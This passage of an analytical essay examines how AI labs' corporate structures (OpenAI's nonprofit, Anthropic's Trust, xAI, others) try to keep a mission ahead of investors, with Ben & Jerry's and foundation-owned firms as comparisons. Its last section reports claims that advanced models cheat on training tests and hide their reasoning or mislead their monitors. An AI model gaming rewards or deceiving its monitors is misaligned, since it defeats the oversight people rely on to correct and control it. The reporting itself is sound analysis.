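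Fried is right about who controlled the company, but his point explains less about the rest of the design. Being a charity did not determine whether investors could make 50 or 100 times their money. OpenAI's initial choice to be a nonprofit was also less constrained than it may now seem, because Musk had suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it before the launch.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

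The failure Anthropic's founders had in mind is harder to identify. According to Fortune, they left partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* dates their discussions about leaving to 2020, soon after OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft, and describes Amodei's worry that market incentives could undermine safety. But he explained the departure itself in terms of trust and shared values.

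If the earlier failure was too much focus on commerce, Anthropic's rules don't address it. The company accepted no limit on products or profits, and its founders believed it had to sell in order to lead. The Trust is better explained by distrust of managers, since it lets people who don't work for the company replace most of its directors. OpenAI's board could already dismiss the company's managers, but some of those managers sat on the board.

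TIME wrote in 2024 that Anthropic's founders wanted to do things differently because of their experience at OpenAI. But this is a journalist's summary from three years later, and the founders left well before OpenAI's structure visibly failed. Amodei approved of Anthropic's structure with hindsight, after the board crisis.

The Trust's unusual structure is better evidence that Anthropic's founders were serious about it. Venture capitalists commonly advise founders to innovate on the product and leave the company's structure alone, and Anthropic's founders ignored that advice. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised them early on, knew of nothing exactly like the result. Founders seldom create a new structure unless they think ordinary ones are inadequate. However, Amodei's stated reason was that markets handle some of AI's risks badly, which would have applied equally if OpenAI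 had never existed.

Fried and Reiter point to a different failure, at Ben & Jerry's. They date Anthropic's arrangements to June 2023, almost two years after Ben & Jerry's directors fell out with Unilever, and argue that the danger of such a dispute can explain the investor override. The timing fits, and an override would have let Unilever remove the directors. But their explanation is inferred from the design, and Anthropic's own was more general. The dispute could not have inspired the Trust itself, because the documents for Anthropic's first funding round, announced two months before the dispute, already provided for a body of this kind.

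### From the board crisis to later labs

Murati and Sutskever each founded a lab without a mission guardian, but this is weak evidence that the OpenAI crisis put them off having one. Ordinary start-ups don't have one either, so a founder who had learned nothing from OpenAI would usually make the same choice.

Murati's reported extra board votes are unusual, so the crisis could plausibly have influenced them, although she has not given it as her reason. Sutskever's plan to sell nothing addresses the pressure to launch products, which began before the crisis, and would not have changed who could dismiss whom.

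Fried and Reiter predict that any future company with guardians will copy Anthropic's override. If several do, and their founding documents mention OpenAI, there will be much better evidence than there is now that OpenAI's crisis influenced later designs.

### Money, control, lawyers and reputation

The need for capital is enough to explain many of the changes, even if no lab learned from an earlier one. According to Fortune, Musk told OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Three months later, OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money. The need for capital also explains the end of the profit cap. Fried and Reiter cite a Reuters report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped company with an uncapped one.

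The need for money does much less to explain why founders accepted restraints. Altman conceded in May 2025 that raising funds would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's Trust also alarmed some potential investors. The need for money can explain why Anthropic became a company instead of a charity, but not why it then gave outsiders a say over its board.

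Founders' wish for control is harder to separate from their stated motives, because the two often lead to the same rule. A charity whose directors choose one another prevents Google from taking control, but it also helps the founders keep control themselves. Altman's first plan for OpenAI made him one of five overseers, and his second made him one of three initial directors. The motives can be told apart only when a rule reduces the founders' power. By that standard, Anthropic's founders look sincere in 2023, when they agreed that trustees would eventually elect most of the board, but less so in 2026, when they took a guaranteed majority of the general shareholder vote.

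Lawyers clearly shaped the details of Anthropic's design, probably including the choice of a Delaware purpose trust. Morley and colleagues drafted the trust and also worked with Feldman, his Harvard colleague Seth Berman and a firm called Ethical Compass Advisors. The account Morley and colleagues published three weeks before OpenAI's board crisis never mentions OpenAI. It gives no sign that the founders told them to fix a particular flaw in OpenAI's structure, but this is weak evidence, since lawyers have good reason not to criticise a client's main rival in public.

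Recruitment mattered to OpenAI's founders from the start. In his first email to Musk about the lab, Altman guessed that they could get many of the world's top fifty or so researchers. A month later he wrote that even Musk's public support would be "really helpful for recruiting". Brockman hoped that OpenAI could enter the field as a "neutral group". A nonprofit gave researchers a reason to turn down Google even if OpenAI didn't match its pay. The founders could still be sincere, because a mission attracts people best when they believe in it. At Anthropic the structure probably mattered less to the first recruits. Seven more OpenAI employees joined the founders soon after the company started, before the Trust existed, and they may simply have trusted their former colleagues.

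### Inflection, xAI and Discovery Loop

Mustafa Suleyman had more reason than most to distrust weak oversight, because he was one of the DeepMind founders who had asked Google for an ethics board. Fortune (2024) describes him as a public face of the company who spoke about the ethical guardrails AI needed. Yet when he co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022, he made it a public benefit corporation, which gives no outside overseer any power. If he had learned at DeepMind that owners ignore advisers, this was an odd choice.

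In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. It also agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, largely to license its software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Four months earlier Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Inflection was still a PBC, but its legal form had no bearing on a deal in which the staff changed employers and the company got paid.

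Musk's choice at xAI fits the claim even less well. He set up the company in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, described this as following OpenAI and Anthropic. The company's stated purpose was "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which does not mention AI. Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in one respect. According to The Decoder, xAI had to let an outsider assess its public impact every year and publish a report.

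xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. (He withdrew that suit in June and filed the one that went to trial in August.) By his own account, OpenAI had shown him that a lab could shed its public purpose once it became valuable. A rule that answered this would have been difficult to repeal, and he chose one that xAI gave up in about a year with little public notice. Fortune was still listing xAI among the public benefit corporations in May 2025, so the company may have kept some of the good reputation after it gave up the obligations.

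Discovery Loop is a more straightforward case, because a founder gave a reason at the time that matches the company's legal form. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and that they made the company a PBC. Dean told The New York Times, in an interview quoted by Axios, that they "might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests".

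But Alphabet, the listed company whose management Dean's team left, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing. Microsoft had the same two roles at OpenAI.

Another lab with former DeepMind staff among its founders, Inherent in London, is also a PBC, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026). By 2026 the form was so common among AI start-ups that choosing it no longer showed much about a founder's view of earlier labs.

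### Why the next threat was different

Founders did learn from earlier labs, but mostly about whom to distrust. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI's managers. Lawyers and the need for money shaped the detailed rules at least as much as earlier failures did, and some rules, such as the profit cap, didn't address any earlier failure.

The founders also designed each structure against a threat they already knew, but each lab then faced a different one. OpenAI's charity was meant to prevent a company from buying the lab, and none has, but OpenAI's staff and largest supplier made the board reverse itself. Anthropic prepared for investors who might put profit first, but its hardest public tests so far have come from competitors' progress and from the Pentagon. Murati's votes protect her from directors and investors, but three of her lab's six co-founders left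 for Meta and OpenAI.

This is partly a sign that the rules worked. A buyer who cannot get control of a lab through its shares has to try something else, so the threat a rule was written for may never appear in its original form. OpenAI's founders had seen Google buy a lab, but they had not yet seen a company get most of what it wanted from a lab by hiring its staff.

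## Can any corporate structure put a mission ahead of investors for long?

OpenAI has had both investors and guardians of its mission since 2019, and Anthropic since 2023, which is too recent to judge how such an arrangement works over the long term. Older companies provide more evidence. Ben & Jerry's, the closest precedent, kept its guardians for 25 years, and foundations have controlled some European companies for much longer.

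### The case against guardians nobody can remove

Fried and Reiter begin with a conflict of interest between investors, who buy shares to make money, and the guardians the company allows to decide how much of that money to give up for a public purpose. The guardians choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out.

The purpose is also vague. A board can tie a manager's pay to profits, but nobody can measure how much a lab benefits humanity, so a company has no good way to reward guardians for doing their job well. Guardians also don't risk losing their seats or pay if they make a bad decision. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", people who act on others' behalf but answer to nobody.

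Most critics expect the guardians of a company's mission to do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. Guardians with strong convictions and nobody to restrain them can cost investors a lot of money and set back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They know of only three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think double trouble happened at the first two.

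### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it to make money and support progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers, and Unilever bought it in 2000. Under the deal, Unilever appointed two of the eleven directors, including the chief executive. The other nine were independent directors who guarded the social mission and the brand.

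The two sides kept their quarrels private for two decades. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because the closure would have devastated the local economy.

The public dispute was over ice cream sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Avi Zinger, who held the Israeli licence, also sold there, and the independent directors wanted those sales to end. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022. Israeli law does not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in some of these places, so in practice leaving the territories meant leaving Israel. The chief executive had the announcement say that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the directors told NBC that this was not their position.

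More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six of these states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period. Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

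The boycott cannot explain all of that. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and $10 billion was less than 7% of the company's value. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, but the Reuters headline they cite linked the resignation to the arrival of an activist investor and to a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

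In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, though not its English one. The directors, whose attempt to end the sales had led to this deal, sued. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers, or on helping them directly. By November 2024 the directors were suing again, claiming that Unilever had broken its promises, which Unilever denied.

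Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's and counted the years they had already served. This forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

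### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter attribute the Israeli dispute to guardians having too much freedom. But the directors' decision backfired because they controlled the brand's mission but not its staff, its money or the sale of foreign rights. If they had controlled those too, Zinger's licence would have run out. OpenAI's directors had full legal control in 2023, but they could not keep their staff or do without Microsoft's computers. In both cases somebody else undid the guardians' decision, so both failures could also support giving guardians more power.

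There is also little evidence that OpenAI's directors set back their own cause. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI may have become less safe because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati, whom they consider among its more safety-minded researchers, eventually left. This is plausible, but they have no measure of OpenAI's safety before and after, and they accept that the directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman.

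Fried and Reiter's point about vague missions is stronger. Ben & Jerry's had listed eleven social priorities, mostly about sustainability, charity and ingredients, and called its mission "nonpartisan". They think a boycott over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside that mission. If directors could stretch a mandate that specific, "benefits all of humanity" leaves far more room for disagreement.

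### Would removable guardians ever act?

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because its investor override, which they call a "kill switch", should keep the trustees from going too far. They think investors probably wouldn't use it if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

Critics can reply that guardians who fear for their seats will not act when it matters. Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little. Guardians can do too little even if everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose the shares of Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier, are worth $500 billion, and a six-month delay to fix a new model would cost investors $20 billion. Releasing the model now would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to other people.

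Investors lose $5 billion on average from an immediate release, so they prefer it to a delay that costs $20 billion. Including the damage to other people raises the average loss to $105 billion, so guardians should choose the delay. Investors would then have a good financial reason to remove the guardians. Public criticism might stop them, but the guardians would have no disaster to point to, only a 1% risk that outsiders could not check.

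Fried and Reiter write mainly about the danger to investors, and say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Investors cannot remove these guardians, but according to the paper, OpenAI's charter lets holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve-month period. The Foundation chooses the replacements, so investors can disrupt the board but can't take it over.

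Nobody has used Anthropic's override, and since the listing its founders have had more influence over it than outside investors have. Fried acknowledged to Gioino that the company had not yet been tested, and said somebody might copy the structure if it worked "for 10 or 15 years".

### Foundations that control companies

It may seem surprising that only three companies have had guardians like these, because self-appointed boards control some very large businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and another foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate company. A foundation is the only shareholder of Carl Zeiss, the German optics company.

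Fried and Reiter leave out companies such as Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors, and the same reasoning applies to Zeiss's parent company. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but their guardians also want the company to make money, because Hershey's trust pays for a school and Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work. Fried and Reiter suggest that the same may be true of most Danish companies of this kind, including Carlsberg.

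Their claim therefore holds, but only on a narrow definition. These companies also weaken part of the argument. The people who run Hershey's trust and Novo Nordisk's foundation are self-appointed too, and investors cannot remove them, yet neither company has had a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Such a crisis seems to require guardians whose purpose clashes with profit, as well as a lack of accountability.

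The law professor Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied companies owned by foundations in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites their work for the finding that these firms are relatively profitable. It also concludes from their study that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps stop the profit motive from taking over, and that these firms do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners".

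OpenAI and Anthropic each follow at most one of these lessons. OpenAI's guardians have a long-term role and a large financial stake to look after, but nearly all also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company, but they serve one-year terms, and four of the original five have left. For this reason, the chapter doubted that they would come to feel like owners.

Good profits are weak evidence that a foundation protects a company's mission. Founders often hand over a company that is already doing well, and if its mission has never conflicted with its profits, nobody knows which the foundation would put first.

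The other big difference is the need for outside money, and it may matter more than Fried and Reiter suggest. Novo Nordisk and Hershey earn money from their products and pay some of it to their foundations. A company that funds itself can ignore its investors for years because it does not need to sell them more shares. The AI labs have needed enormous sums from outside. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, and nearly four times as much in November. Investors who cannot dismiss a lab's guardians can still refuse to buy more shares. A lab could escape this pressure by earning enough to pay for its own computers, but it would probably have to sell a great deal of AI to do so.

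### How good intentions wear away

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. In their explanation, this can happen even if shareholders are not greedy. Suppose a bidder offers 10% more than the market price for a clean company, planning to make it dirtier and more profitable. An investor who owns one share in a million may dislike the plan, but knows that one share will not decide the outcome. Selling brings a sure gain and almost no feeling of responsibility, so most investors sell. Directors who see this coming may make the company dirtier themselves to keep bidders away.

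A hostile bidder can't easily buy control of OpenAI or Anthropic, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees and suppliers who own shares can cause the same drift away from the mission. Employees who receive only a salary have reason to be cautious, since a reckless employer may go bankrupt. Owning shares makes risk more attractive because they profit if it succeeds. When OpenAI's employees sold shares to Thrive Capital in early 2024, the sale valued the company at almost three times its value a year earlier.

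The chapter considers paying employees more shares if their company meets safety goals and avoids accidents, as judged by an outside body like Anthropic's Trust. But such awards usually pay out after three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. A lab could instead pay staff in cash, which it might raise by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals. Few investors would want these bonds, which looks like a decisive objection given how much the labs now spend.

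Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable. According to Board Agenda, he knew of no structure that had reliably prevented drift. He also wanted directors with "cognitive distance", who see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. He suspected that OpenAI's old board had too little of this distance because it contained many AI experts, and that its more business-minded replacement might too. If he is right, appointing more safety researchers would not be enough to fix a weak board.

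### The case for outside rules

Tallarita concluded that once AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug", and that governments had to take charge of catastrophic risks. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members, also came to favour regulation.

Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, explains how the law might keep a company's mission ahead of its investors. Leo Strine is a former chief justice of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. He calls it "nonsense" to assume, as some corporate lawyers do, that shareholders profit only after a company has paid everyone with a legitimate claim on it. Companies that sell harmful products often pay out profits for years, and their shareholders keep the money even if the victims never receive full compensation. Strine compares competition without strict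 rules to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half.

For harms that courts already handle, Strine would start with strict liability, which makes a company pay for the damage its AI does even if the company took reasonable care. Ignorance of how the AI worked would be no excuse. Courts might later accept a defence from companies with reliable evidence that their system was safer than human judgement alone.

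Strict liability would make Alder's investors take other people's losses into account, but only up to the value of the company. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so its investors would still lose only $5 billion on average by releasing the model immediately. Strine would make individual investors pay if the company could not, which would close much of this gap but would be extremely hard to enforce against millions of shareholders. Liability therefore works well for ordinary harms, but to prevent a catastrophe, governments would probably need rules that apply before a release, such as compulsory testing.

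Governments can give way to companies too. Strine warns that companies spend heavily to weaken the rules that bind them, and Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, resources or political strength to police OpenAI effectively.

### Why an imperfect structure can still help

Tallarita accepted that good corporate governance could help until governments acted. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides for a conference in Hamburg, goes further and describes corporate governance as already regulating AI. It opens with the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, who fought over the future of AI in terms of charities and corporate control instead of taking their case to Congress.

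OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is a better example. The nonprofit had fired Altman but could not keep him out. Two years later, two attorneys general were still able to obtain safety terms without a new AI law, because the nonprofit was a charity.

Directors can also do useful work without defeating investors in a vote. Strine recommends that boards watch the company's AI in use and set up a committee for the company's main business risks, because an audit committee is already busy with the accounts. Strine also wants employees to have more room to raise honest concerns. These modest steps would give directors some of the independent information that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023.

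The public record probably makes guardians of a company's mission look worse than they are, because Ben & Jerry's Waterbury factory stayed open with little publicity while the dispute over Israel led to lawsuits and headlines.

Fried and Reiter object that guardians at one or two labs will do society little good, because rivals without guardians will take whatever opportunities those labs give up. This is a serious problem for a lab that wants to stop developing advanced AI while its rivals continue. It matters less if the guardians want a month to repair a fault in their own company's model, since a rival's launch would not make that model safer.

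### Models that staff do not want to release

These structures already face a hard test. On 24 November 2026, four days after Anthropic completed its share sale, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources described the debates and said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

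Part of the problem is that one training method rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled their monitors about it. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

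The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how widespread these views are. But the report gives some reason to doubt that staff with shares will push a lab towards profit, since many of these employees presumably own shares that would lose value if their company held back its best model. They could threaten to leave, as OpenAI staff did to bring Altman back in 2023, though they would need to persuade far more colleagues than have spoken to Axios.

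OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the main stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security. Its spokesperson added, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees can try to stop one through the directors they elect. But under one proposal that Mills describes, companies would keep their strongest models in-house and give customers limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. A lab could then make money from a model it considered too dangerous to release, and the committee's and trustees' powers might not cover that.

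OpenAI's committee may have authority over that as well, because it oversees model development and has the right to approve any action relating to safety and security. Anthropic's trustees could again act only through their directors. Stopping training altogether would be harder still at either company, because it would put future models at risk while the company still had to pay for computing.
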